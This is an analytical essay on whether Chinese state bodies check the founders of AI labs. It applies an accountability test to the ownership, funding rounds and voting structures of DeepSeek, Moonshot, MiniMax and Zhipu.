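# Founder-owned Chinese AI labs and state oversight as a check on their leaders

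## What counts as a check on the head of an AI company

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, best known for capable language models whose parameters anyone may download and run. Liang Wenfeng founded it, initially funded it with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and holds nearly all the votes. Outside investors bought into the company in two rounds in 2026, but only a state AI fund in the first round received votes, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*.

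No shareholder can outvote Liang, but he still has to defer to Chinese officials on what his product may say and on staff travel. Regulators audit how language models answer politically sensitive questions, according to a Carnegie Endowment history of China's AI policy. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that since the spring of 2026 DeepSeek's leading engineers have also needed official approval to travel abroad.

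Several other Chinese AI developers have founders with almost as much control, and the same officials oversee them. The state may do for these companies what boards and shareholders are supposed to do elsewhere, or it may be another authority they must obey. Which is true depends on what "check" means, and people use the word loosely.

### Why control of an AI company matters

Founder control is a founder's power to decide what the company does and to stay in office against the wishes of the other owners. It is common outside AI, and at a furniture company, for example, it is mostly a problem for the other owners. The head of an AI company also has the practical power to retrain, restrict or shut down a model, which the following sections call correction authority.

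A language model's behaviour depends partly on its parameters, which are set during training, and partly on the standing instructions and filters that the company adds when it runs the model for the public. The company can change any of these. Further training takes time and computing power, but a new standing instruction can take minutes to write, and it reaches every user of the service at once, usually without notice. A car maker, by contrast, has to recall a million cars to alter them, and a mechanic can then remove and inspect the new part.

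Outsiders also have trouble seeing such a change. A language model gives each user a separate reply, while millions of people can read the same social media post. The Carnegie Endowment uses this difference to explain why Chinese officials may worry less about an occasional forbidden answer from a chatbot than about a viral post. The same difference should make a deliberate slant harder to catch, since users don't have the same text to compare.

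Someone has to have the authority to correct a model. If it starts giving dangerous advice, users are better off when one person can have it withdrawn the same day. But the same power also lets that person make the model serve its owner's interests.

Publishing a model's parameters, known as releasing open weights, limits the control that Liang and Chinese regulators have over it. Anyone who downloads a DeepSeek model and runs it on their own machines has the authority to correct that copy, and neither Liang nor a regulator can recall it. Liang and the regulators still have power over the service DeepSeek runs and its future releases.

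### The usual outside checks

In most countries a company's leader has to reckon with some mixture of the following:

- A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive and refuse to approve a budget, a merger or a share issue.
- Shareholders with votes can replace the board. Those without votes can sell, or decline to put in more money.
- Lenders can write conditions into a loan and demand repayment if the company breaks them.
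- Courts can order the company to stop, award damages to people it has harmed and, where there is a crime, imprison its leader.
- Regulators can demand documents, impose fines, and refuse or withdraw permission to offer a product.
- The press can publish what the leader would prefer to keep quiet.
- Staff can object, refuse, resign or leak, and are often the first to know.

A founder with voting control, meaning enough votes to decide company resolutions, can outvote the other shareholders and choose the directors who are supposed to supervise him, so neither group can check him. Lenders have little hold over a company funded by its founder or by share sales. That leaves courts, regulators, the press and staff, and most of these depend on one another. A newspaper cannot fine anybody, and a court mostly learns what the parties to a case bring before it. Where some of the usual checks are missing,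 another body may act as a substitute check, and in China the obvious candidate is the state.

### Checking and controlling

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", his word for whoever hears the account. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union.

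He counts fines, forced resignations, ruinous publicity and vetoes as consequences. Some consequence must be possible, even if the forum never imposes it, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Openness alone is not enough either, because an AI company can post a safety report on its website without anyone in particular questioning it.

Bovens separates this from control, which he glosses as "having power over" someone. Control can run entirely in advance, through orders, directives, money or legislation, without anyone having to explain themselves to anyone. Accountability is one form of it among many. (The French *contrôle*, he notes, has a narrower and more reactive sense, which is close to what "check" means here.)

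A controller is anyone who can direct a company or its models to their own ends. Someone who can only stop others is not a controller, though the distinction is not always clear. Bovens counts the power to amend a decision as a consequence, along with the power to block it, and a body that amends enough decisions ends up making them. Similarly, a regulator that keeps rejecting a product until it takes one particular form is designing the product.

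### A four-part test

Bovens's definition leaves open who the forum is. A superior qualifies, and by the same token so might a committee that the founder appointed last week. Nor does the definition itself require the forum to answer to anybody. For both points an older text is more useful, James Madison's *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 in defence of the proposed American constitution. (Alexander Hamilton claimed it too, though the internal evidence favours Madison.) Put together, the two sources suggest four conditions for an outside check:

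1. It is independent of the company's leader.
2. It can find out what the leader does.
3. It can stop or punish what the leader does.
4. It is itself answerable to the people affected.

Madison wanted the members of each branch of government to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and to depend on them as little as possible for their pay. He allowed other branches to appoint judges because judges with permanent tenure soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. This suggests that who can remove an official matters more than who appointed them. Madison also thought that officials need a personal motive to resist the other branches, as well as the legal means: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." An inspector whose promotion depends on the success of the company under inspection has the legal means to check it but little motive to do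 so.

It is hard to find out what the head of a company has done. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who is responsible for it. Founder control eases this problem because there is an obvious person to ask. With AI models, the difficulty lies more in the product, because a biased instruction may leave no mark that a user could point to. A checker therefore needs the training records, the standing instructions, or an engineer who is willing to talk.

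The power to stop or punish has to be usable as well as legal. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, whose account of accountability includes building "capabilities for sanctioning." For AI, that presumably means having people who can test a model. A power can also be too blunt. A regulator that can only close a company down has much the same problem that Madison saw in giving a president an absolute veto over the legislature. He doubted that the veto would be safe or sufficient, because a president might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

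Answerability is the most demanding of the four. Bovens traces the word "accountability" to the reign of William I of England, who in 1085 required the property holders of his realm to render a count of their possessions. The king held his subjects to account, but nobody held him to account. In the modern sense, citizens call the authorities to account. In parliamentary systems they do so through a chain in which civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and parliament to the voters. A state that makes companies report to it may be doing what William did, or it may be one link in such a chain, and the companies' paperwork could look the same in both cases.

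Madison argued that a government must be able to control the governed, and that something must then "oblige it to controul itself." He relied mainly on the government's dependence on the people, with rival offices as a further precaution. He also considered a hereditary or self-appointed authority that stands above society and protects its weaker members from the stronger, but he called this a precarious security because such an authority may side with the strong or turn against both.

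Both writers had public power in mind, and it is fair to object that a company belongs to its owners, who are entitled to run it. For most decisions, such as which office building Liang rents, that objection is right and no check is needed. The case for a check covers only uses of correction authority that affect people who have no say in the company. When it is used that way, the founder's position looks much more like public office than like owning a shop.

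Few of the usual checks fully meet the fourth condition. Lenders answer to their own shareholders, and a newspaper may answer mainly to its proprietor. It seems more sensible to treat all four conditions as matters of degree and to let several bodies satisfy them jointly. Bovens does the same with ombudsmen and audit offices, which can usually expose a fault but not correct it, and leave parliament to apply the pressure.

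To illustrate the test, suppose a founder runs a chat assistant with fifty million users and also owns a chain of pharmacies. He orders his engineers to train the assistant to recommend his own brand of painkiller to anyone who mentions a headache.

Suppose first that the law gives an auditor access to the training records. She finds the order, blocks the new version until the engineers remove the preference, and publishes her reasons. The founder can appeal to a court, and an elected legislature can dismiss her if she does the job badly. She has no painkiller of her own to sell and cannot put anything into the model, so she meets all four conditions.

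Now suppose instead that a rival owner buys control of the company. She reads the same records, cancels the order, and has the engineers train the assistant to recommend the painkiller that her own pharmacies sell. She is independent of the founder, knows what he did, and has stopped him as completely as the auditor did. She therefore meets three of the four conditions, but the user with the headache is no better off.

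The same person can play both roles. If the auditor says she will clear the next version sooner once the assistant stops repeating complaints about her office, she is still a check on the pharmacy business, but she has become a controller of how the assistant handles those complaints. The test therefore works better on one power at a time than on a whole institution. This matters a good deal for the Chinese state, which acts on AI companies through many bodies with different powers.

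### The Chinese bodies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's internet regulator. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it started with online content and expanded into cybersecurity, data and algorithms between 2020 and 2022. It oversees AI services offered to the public, and developers must register generative AI services with it through a procedure called filing.

TC260, a technical committee associated with the CAC, writes national cybersecurity standards. It turns the CAC's rules, which tend to be broad, into detailed requirements that a developer can follow. The Carnegie Endowment considers the committee's security requirements for generative AI services the most important of these documents.

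The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning ministry, is mainly concerned with economic growth. It was the second of seven bodies to sign the 2023 rules on generative AI, after the CAC. The order of signatures in Chinese government roughly reflects influence, and the Carnegie Endowment interprets the NDRC's position as a sign that growth had become more important relative to control.

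The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) supervises manufacturing, telecommunications and software, and runs the licensing system for commercial internet services.

The Chinese Communist Party has its own organisation, which runs alongside the government and directs it. Its unit inside a company is a Party branch, made up of employees who are Party members. The branch answers to a higher Party committee, not to the company's board.

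The national AI fund is a state investment fund that buys stakes in AI companies. It put one billion yuan (about $150 million) into each of DeepSeek's two funding rounds, according to figures from the technology publication The Information cited in 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). That was under one per cent of the 105.5 billion yuan raised in the second round.

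## How Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek

Liang controls DeepSeek partly through shares in his own name and partly through partnerships whose votes he controls. Outside investors put more than 135 billion yuan (about $20 billion) into the company in 2026 without weakening his control. Most of the evidence comes from China's company register, which lists each shareholder's stake but not private agreements between shareholders.

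### High-Flyer's money and the 2023 founding

High-Flyer is a hedge fund business in Zhejiang province that uses computer models to trade. According to Exovera's *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025), a profile compiled from Chinese company records, High-Flyer's oldest company dates from June 2015, and the business made its first trade using deep learning, the technique behind language models, in October 2016. Liang was the controlling shareholder. High-Flyer built its own computing system, Fire-Flyer II, for research.

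In May 2023, High-Flyer gave the name DeepSeek to a new, independent organisation that would build large language models and aim for human-level AI, according to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023). The company was established on 17 July 2023. It began with one million yuan of registered capital, according to 东方财富网's *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026). In August, it raised this capital to ten million yuan, and a partnership based in Ningbo became its main shareholder.

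Registered capital is the amount that shareholders formally commit to contribute. Their votes are normally proportional to their shares of it, but investors who join later usually pay far more than the nominal amount for their shares.

High-Flyer provided all of DeepSeek's funding until 2026, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Little of that money can have been registered capital. The registered capital of ten million yuan is about $1.4 million, while DeepSeek estimated that the computing time for one model, V3, cost $5.6 million. High-Flyer may have lent the rest, paid it in as reserves or let DeepSeek use its machines, but the accounts that would show this are not public.

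Liang could have taken outside money much earlier. In March 2025 he was turning investors away, reportedly because he feared they would interfere with his free, open models (Nover, *DeepSeek says no to outside investment*).

### Who holds the shares

In January 2025, DeepSeek's two registered shareholders were Liang, with 1%, and Ningbo Cheng'en Enterprise Management Consulting Partnership, with 99%. Neither is a High-Flyer company, although news reports often say that High-Flyer owns DeepSeek. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026), for example, names Zhejiang High-Flyer Asset Management as the owner.

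Cheng'en had three partners of its own:

- Liang held 50.1%.
- Ningbo Chengxin, another partnership, held 49.8%. Liang was a partner there too, alongside Zheng Dawei and Chen Zhe, both senior managers at High-Flyer.
- Ningbo Chengpu, a small company, held 0.1%.

Some of the people who run High-Flyer own part of DeepSeek, but the fund itself does not. If it did, everyone with a stake in High-Flyer would also have an indirect stake in DeepSeek, and High-Flyer's managers would have a say in how to vote the fund's DeepSeek shares.

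To find what Liang really owns, one has to follow each intermediate partnership back to its owners. The result is called a look-through interest. Exovera gives 84.29% for DeepSeek, in a table that presents the figure as the High-Flyer group's holding, which may be one source of the confusion. It fits Liang personally much better. The same table has 68.21% for both Chengxin and Chengpu. If that is Liang's share of each, he owned 50.1% of Cheng'en directly and another 34.0% through the other two partners, or 84.1% in all. His interest in DeepSeek was then:

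1% + (99% × 84.1%) = 84.3%

In a limited partnership, the managing partner makes the decisions, including how to vote any shares the partnership holds, even if the limited partners own most of it. The limited partners supply money and share the profits. Chengpu is the managing partner of Chengxin, and its token 0.1% stake in Cheng'en suggests that it probably manages that partnership too. If so, Liang, who appears to own about two-thirds of Chengpu, would control Cheng'en's votes as well as receiving most of its profits.

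### The April 2026 capital increase

In April 2026 DeepSeek raised its registered capital from 10 million to 15 million yuan, and Liang supplied the whole increase. His subscription rose from 100,000 yuan to 5.1 million, which took his direct stake from 1% to 34%. Cheng'en's subscription stayed at 9.9 million yuan, so its stake fell to 66%.

Liu, in *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital*, put Liang's effective ownership after the change at 84.3%. That cannot be squared with the earlier figure unless somebody also rearranged Cheng'en. If x is Liang's share of Cheng'en, then:

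34% + (66% × x) = 84.3%, so x = 76.2%

The January 2025 register gives x = 84.1%. With that value, Liang's interest after the increase comes to 89.5%, not 84.3%.

Later figures support 84.1%. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese AI companies' share registers, calculated Liang's interest as 81.6% in August 2026. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) gives 67.42% for November. Both figures again imply that Liang holds about 84.1% of Cheng'en. The 84.3% in April was most likely the old number, carried over after Liang had bought more shares.

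The new direct stake also gave him a veto. Under Chinese company law, a "special resolution" needs two-thirds of shareholders' votes. A shareholder with 34% can therefore block one, because the others together hold only 66%. According to Digitimes' *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake*, the veto covers changes to the company's charter, increases or reductions of capital, mergers and dissolution.

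Liang hardly needed a veto if he already controlled Cheng'en's 66%. A veto would have protected him if he had lost control of Cheng'en, say in a quarrel with his High-Flyer colleagues. He lost the veto when new investors came in over the summer and his direct stake fell to 31.0%, below one-third. He has depended on the partnerships since.

### The June 2026 round

Liang was the biggest contributor to DeepSeek's first outside funding round, investing around 20 billion yuan of his own money out of a total of about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion). Before the round closed, some speculated that a large state semiconductor fund would lead it, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Guiji Guancha Pro (2026), a Chinese technology publication, lists 10 billion yuan from the internet company Tencent, 5 billion from the battery maker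 CATL, and 3 billion each from NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital.

The commercial investors hold their stake in DeepSeek indirectly, as limited partners in a new partnership, Hangzhou Chengli, which took 8.52% of the company. Liang owns 99% of the partnership's managing partner, Hangzhou Chengce (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*). Tencent, the largest partner with about a third of Chengli, is therefore entitled to the profits from its part of the shares, but Liang's company casts the votes. The investors also agreed not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek lists on a stock exchange sooner. They have no board seats, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026).

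It is unclear what Liang got for his 20 billion yuan. At the price the others paid, it would have bought him nearly 6% of the company. But Chengli and the national AI fund account for all the registered capital added in that round, and Chengli's known partners leave no share for him. He may have given the money to the company without taking new shares, or the reported total may include what he paid in April.

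The national AI fund is the exception to the structure. It bought its shares directly and votes them. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) gives its stake as about 0.28%, and an unlikely company confirms the price. Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker, had put money into one of the investing funds and had to disclose it. According to Reuters, that fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which implies a value of about 351 billion yuan for the whole. One billion divided by 351 billion is 0.28%. (Other valuations are in circulation, including 400 billion from one of Jiang's sources, but on that figure the stake would be smaller still.)

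A shareholder needs more than a hundred times that many votes to block a special resolution, so the fund can't block anything with its votes alone. It has the legal rights of a direct shareholder, which include inspecting the minutes and financial reports. Tencent has no such right at DeepSeek itself. 虎嗅网 describes the fund's vote as a channel for matters of computing power, which would make it narrower than an ordinary vote, but none of the other accounts mentions such a limit. Any other influence the fund has comes from being part of the state.

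### The July suspension

DeepSeek began a second funding round within weeks. It then told some would-be investors orally that they would not be signing agreements in the coming days as they had expected to. Fan and Li reported the pause on 25 July, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter.

A transcript of remarks attributed to Liang had just spread online. In it, he supposedly discussed Chinese AI's reliance on chips from the American company Nvidia and its persistent lag behind the United States at a meeting with investors during the first round. Fan and Li's sources said the suspension stemmed partly from his frustration at the coverage. Bloomberg, where Fan and Li work, could not verify the transcript, and DeepSeek did not comment.

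If the sources are right, this episode suggests that the investors needed Liang more than he needed them. Investors who dislike a founder's conduct can usually threaten to withhold money. Here Liang broke off the talks after investors had apparently let a private conversation leak, and he suffered no visible harm from doing so. The talks resumed, and the round ended up many times larger than the minimum of 10 billion yuan that Fan and Li had reported in July.

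In at least one meeting, Liang had also pledged to investors that he would keep developing open-source models while pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities). His managers told investors that research would come before short-term sales. Jiang's source recalls Liang saying that DeepSeek had no interest in anything that did not make its models more intelligent.

These pledges are probably some evidence of his intentions. He had turned down money in 2025 for much the same reason, and he has given investors little ground to expect quick profits. But no outsider is known to have the power to enforce the pledges. If Liang stopped publishing his models' parameters, Tencent could complain, but Liang's company would still decide how Tencent's shares in the partnership were voted.

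### The October 2026 round and the state's money

The second round closed in October with 105.5 billion yuan, at a reported valuation of 615.5 billion, though the register implies about 605 billion. 刘 attributes the round's growth to investors' enthusiasm, which led DeepSeek to raise its target twice. 凤凰网's account, taken from The Information, emphasizes rising costs more. During the four months of talks, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan. DeepSeek also wanted reserves in case an AI bubble burst.

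State investors supplied about 27% of the money, compared with 2% in June. Almost none of the new state money carries voting rights, so the increase gives the state less influence over the company than it might suggest.

The investors again joined a partnership, this time Hangzhou Chengyan, which holds 17.265% of DeepSeek. Liang's company Hangzhou Chengce manages this one too. According to 郑, Chengce's share of Chengyan fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% when the 31 outside partners joined. That share corresponds to a contribution of about 5,000 yuan ($750), but Chengce directs the votes on shares that cost the investors more than 100 billion yuan.

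*DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists each partner's share of the partnership. The state-linked partners are China Mobile and the investment arm of the broker CITIC Securities (7.65% each), a fund linked to the insurer China Life (4.78%), China Telecom (2.87%), two vehicles of the investment bank CICC (1.91% combined) and a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC (1.60%). Together they hold about 26.5% of the partnership, or 4.6% of DeepSeek, and have no votes.

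The national AI fund seems to have invested its second billion yuan directly in DeepSeek, as it did its first. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3.471 million yuan in November, and Chengyan took 3.439 million of that, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). The remaining 32,000 yuan represents about 0.16% of the company, which is what a billion yuan would have bought at the round's price. The partners' contributions also suggest a direct investment. Tencent's 10 billion yuan bought 9.57% of Chengyan, so the partnership raised about 104.5 billion, one billion less than the whole round. If the fund bought these shares, and if they carry votes like the earlier ones, it now has about 0.4% of the votes.

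The table shows the shareholder register after each change. The April look-through figure uses the 84.1% share of Cheng'en, and the fund's November stake is based on the inference above.

| | January 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered capital (million yuan) | 10.0 | 15.0 | 16.4 | 19.9 |
| Liang, directly | 1% | 34% | 31.0% | 25.6% |
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 99% | 66% | 60.2% | 49.7% |
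| Investors' partnerships | none | none | 8.5% | 24.3% |
| National AI fund | none | none | 0.28% | about 0.4% |
| Liang's look-through interest | 84.3% | 89.5% | 81.6% | 67.4% |

Liang's economic interest has fallen by more than a fifth since April, but his voting control has barely changed. His own shares and the two investors' partnerships carry 49.9% of the votes, which is enough to veto any special resolution. Cheng'en brings the total to 99.6%.

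State investors were no more successful than private ones in bargaining over this. 杨 was told that at least one state investor stayed out because its own rules barred investing through such a structure. Others passed requests to DeepSeek through fund managers and were generally told there was nothing to negotiate. DeepSeek screened the investors, rejecting at least one that several funds had wanted to bring in, and gave those it accepted little information about itself.

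In China, a state-owned telephone company may well have influence over a firm without having a vote. But that influence would come from the state's other powers rather than from the telephone company's shares, and it would have had much the same influence without investing.

### What a stock listing would reveal

DeepSeek is preparing to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. 郑 cites a newspaper report in which an unnamed insider confirmed that DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities for the listing. 刘 relays market reports that it plans to submit a prospectus by the end of 2026 and begin trading in 2027. In September, DeepSeek hired Yan Wentao from the investment firm Hillhouse as chief financial officer. According to the leaked transcript, Liang said that the founders never set out to take the company public.

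As a private company DeepSeek has no routine duty to disclose anything, and the public owes even the price of the June round to a luggage maker. A STAR Market prospectus would have to include:

- several years of audited accounts
- the person who ultimately controls the company, and each entity through which that control runs
- dealings with related parties, such as High-Flyer
- any special voting arrangements

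The prospectus should clarify who manages Cheng'en, how High-Flyer's money reached DeepSeek and what became of Liang's 20 billion yuan. After listing, DeepSeek would have to publish regular reports and appoint independent directors, who must make up at least a third of a listed Chinese company's board. CITIC Securities would help vet the prospectus, but it has an interest in the result because its investment arm put about 8 billion yuan into the second round.

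Liang could keep control of DeepSeek after a listing. If DeepSeek issued new shares amounting to 10% of the enlarged company, and both investors' partnerships dissolved and their members started voting for themselves, Liang and Cheng'en would still have about 68% of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed to pass a special resolution. He could lose that margin by selling shares or issuing more, but he would decide whether to do either.

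A prospectus would also reveal little about how Liang uses his correction authority. Securities rules exist to protect investors, so they would require DeepSeek to disclose a loan from High-Flyer, but probably not a new standing instruction to the chatbot unless it was likely to affect profits.

### The private checks that remain

DeepSeek's formal officers are not well placed to resist Liang. In January 2025, Pei Tian was its executive director and general manager. Pei was still its legal representative, the person who signs for the company, in August 2026. The company's supervisor in January 2025, legally responsible for overseeing the directors, was Wang Miaojun. Wang also worked for another of Liang's companies, as head of compliance at High-Flyer's main fund business. Exovera adds that DeepSeek's researchers all reported directly to Liang.

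Investors can still refuse to put in more money. This threat is weak for now because DeepSeek has just raised over 150 billion yuan in five months and turned investors away. It could become serious if chip prices keep rising and AI share prices fall, because a founder who needs a third funding round in a bad year may have to offer voting rights to get it. Investors may also have contractual rights that a court would enforce, but the terms are private.

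Business customers have more freedom than investors. Some of the internet companies in the second round plan to work with DeepSeek, according to 杨's sources, and they can switch to another provider if its models get worse or start to favour someone. With open weights, they can also run an older version themselves. Their ability to leave puts some pressure on Liang over quality and price, but it does less to protect ordinary chatbot users, who are unlikely to notice a subtle change.

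Leaks and press reports can embarrass Liang, and the July episode suggests that he minds and responds by telling outsiders less.

The remaining possible check on Liang is his staff, who know most about what the company does to its models and are hard to replace. Liu reported in April that some key researchers had left for rivals such as ByteDance and Xiaomi, and listed this among the reasons Liang might reconsider his aversion to outside money. If the departures did sway him, they had more effect than any shareholder is known to have had. But DeepSeek's staff have fewer options than before, because the leading engineers now need official approval to travel abroad.

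## Who controls Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu, StepFun and ByteDance

All of DeepSeek's known owners are listed on a single Chinese share register or hold their stakes through entities that are. Most of its competitors grew with funding from venture capital, much of it in dollars, and several have split their ownership between two companies in different countries. Their founders have mostly kept control too, but they have a smaller share of the profits than Liang, and usually more people are in a position to object to their decisions.

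### The two-layer structure

The upper company is usually in the Cayman Islands, with a Hong Kong subsidiary beneath it. Venture investors buy shares in the Cayman company, and its shares trade publicly if the business lists. The lower company is in mainland China, where it employs the staff, holds the licences and earns the revenue.

China restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, so the Cayman company often cannot simply own the Chinese one. The usual way round this is a variable interest entity (VIE), a company that someone else controls through contracts instead of shares:

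1. The founder, perhaps with a few colleagues, holds the Chinese company's shares on paper.
2. The Cayman company sets up a subsidiary in China and owns it outright.
3. The subsidiary signs contracts with the Chinese company and its shareholders. The Chinese company pays over its profits as service fees. The shareholders sign away their votes and promise to sell their shares to the subsidiary on request.

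A founder who owns 99% of such a Chinese company may therefore be entitled to little of its profit, and on paper may not even control its votes. In practice, these limits depend on whether the contracts can be enforced. If the founder ignores them, the investors have to go to a Chinese court and sue the person who runs the business.

The Chinese register is public but omits whatever the founders and foreign funds hold abroad. The Cayman register, which is generally closed to the public, lists the investors who financed the group. According to WireScreen, Chinese government money mostly enters through the mainland company, so the Cayman register would not show it.

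Some companies are now removing the offshore layer, partly under pressure from regulators. StepFun did so in April 2026. Moonshot first sought an exemption, then told shareholders in May that it would start dismantling its offshore structure, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Caixin Global's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026) explains that regulators question why a company with plenty of domestic capital needs a foreign parent. Regulators can trace a company's owners more easily if the Chinese company lists in Hong Kong directly. State investors also have reason to prefer this, because they need approval for an overseas investment to hold shares in a foreign parent.

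### Moonshot

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi chatbot, still had both layers when WireScreen examined it in August 2026. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, held 51.8% of the Beijing company. In April, Caixin Global had put his stake at 78.968%. Some of the difference may come from investors moving their holdings onshore ahead of the restructuring, but Moonshot has not explained it.

Going by the Beijing register, Yang's 51.8% is enough to pass any ordinary resolution, including one to elect directors, so nobody could remove him against his will. But Moonshot's Cayman company holds its mainland business through a VIE, according to The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing*, and Yang may have signed away some or all of his Beijing votes under the VIE contracts.

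If so, the voting rights in the Cayman company matter more, and these are not public. Caixin Global reports that Moonshot raised $2.2 billion offshore from investors including Alibaba, Tencent, the venture firm HongShan and the delivery company Meituan. Venture investors commonly ask for board seats and vetoes, and some of Moonshot's investors may have them. Even the size of the largest stakes is uncertain. Reports of Alibaba's stake range from the mid-teens to 36%, and WireScreen declines to pick a figure.

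Some of this should become clear when Moonshot dismantles the structure, because each offshore investor will have to exchange Cayman shares for shares in the Chinese company. If investors who are not yet on the Beijing register received, say, 40% of the enlarged company, Yang's 51.8% would shrink to about 31%. He would then need allies or a special voting arrangement to keep control. Moonshot has reportedly filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of $50 billion, according to Forkast, and it would have to explain in a public prospectus how he plans to keep control.

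### The state money behind Moonshot's investors

The Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders, and none is a government body. They are Yang, Tencent's investment vehicle, and various funds, partnerships and individuals. WireScreen then followed each holder back to its ultimate owners and found eighteen government bodies, with a combined look-through interest of 18.1%:

| Government body | Look-through interest |
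|---|---|
| National Council for Social Security Fund (the national pension reserve) | 7.4% |
| Shenzhen Municipal Finance Bureau | 2.7% |
| The central government's state-asset commission | 1.3% |
| Yangzhou Municipal People's Government | 1.0% |
| Shanghai's state-asset commission | 0.8% |
| Thirteen others | 0.1% to 0.6% each |

The 18.1% can fairly be called a hidden state stake in Kimi when describing who profits, but it is a poor measure of influence. The manager of each fund votes the fund's shares, as Liang's company does for DeepSeek's investors. The eighteen bodies also have different interests. The pension reserve needs returns to pay pensioners, while the city of Yangzhou may mostly want companies to open offices there. Some of the bodies may not have known that their money was going to Moonshot.

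Even if all eighteen held their shares directly and voted together, they would have little more than half the votes needed to block a special resolution.

State investors can still gain influence in other ways. A fund manager who hopes that Shenzhen will invest in the next fund has a reason to listen to the city. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told China Daily that state-backed investors increasingly offer AI companies computing power and data as well as capital. A company that depends on an investor's computers has to listen to that investor, whatever its registered shareholding. Such influence seems more likely from a city government that has chosen to back a local company than from a pension reserve separated from the company by four contracts.

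### MiniMax

MiniMax, a Shanghai company that makes chatbots and video generators, is the easiest of the five to study. Its Cayman parent has traded in Hong Kong since January 2026, so its full shareholder register is public. Yan Junjie, its founder, chairman and chief executive, controls it through weighted voting rights. His Class B shares carry ten votes each, compared with one for the Class A shares that the public can buy.

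In its prospectus, MiniMax (2025) put Yan's votes at listing at 72.05%. The share counts confirm this. He had 74.1 million Class B shares and 5 million Class A shares, out of totals of 81.1 million and 224.3 million:

(74.1 × 10 + 5.0) ÷ (81.1 × 10 + 224.3) = 72.05%

By August 2026, after MiniMax had sold more shares, his economic interest had fallen to 22.65%, according to MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). By the same calculation, he held 69.1% of the votes. MiniMax could issue another 410 million Class A shares, more than doubling its share count, before he lost his voting majority, and he would then own about a tenth of the company.

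MiniMax's prospectus names Yan and his holding companies as the controlling shareholders. Some news reports get this wrong. Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*, for example, names Alibaba, Tencent, the games company miHoYo and the investment firm IDG instead.

Hong Kong's listing rules do limit what he can do with his votes. On five "reserved matters", every share has one vote, and Yan's 69.1% becomes 22.65%. MiniMax's *Share Capital*, a chapter of its draft listing document, lists them:

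- amending the company's constitution
- changing the rights attached to a class of shares
- appointing or removing independent directors
- appointing or removing the auditors
- winding up the company voluntarily

The third of these matters most for removing a chief executive. MiniMax's board has nine members: four executives including Yan, two non-executive directors and three independent ones. Yan's service contract lets the company dismiss him as an executive director with two months' notice. In principle, the five directors who are not executives could outvote the four executives to dismiss him. Yan could then use his 69.1% to replace the two who are not independent, but he would need other shareholders' support to remove the three independent directors.

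His extra votes also lapse if he dies or leaves the board, or if the stock exchange decides that he is incapacitated or no longer fit to be a director, according to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). No exchange has a similar power over Liang while DeepSeek stays private.

In August 2026, MiniMax's board asked for fresh authority to issue shares worth up to 20% of the company without waiting for the next annual meeting. The rules barred Yan from voting in favour because issuing the shares would dilute the other shareholders. These rules protect investors' money, but they would do much less to stop a founder who wanted to change what the chatbot tells people.

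### Zhipu

Zhipu came out of the computer science department at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It trades in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas and has proposed renaming itself Z.AI. Knowledge Atlas' *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* describes a joint-stock company established in mainland China, so Zhipu has no offshore parent company to dismantle. None of its shares carry extra votes.

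Eight shareholders who have agreed to vote the same way control Zhipu. They include the co-founders Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, the chairman Liu Debing and the chief executive Zhang Peng. The group had 36.96% of the votes in April 2025, according to DIGITIMES, and 30.2% at listing, according to WireScreen, which cites the prospectus. etnet's *Company Information* lists Liu as the group's largest holder, at 20.82%, which probably includes shares that he controls but does not own.

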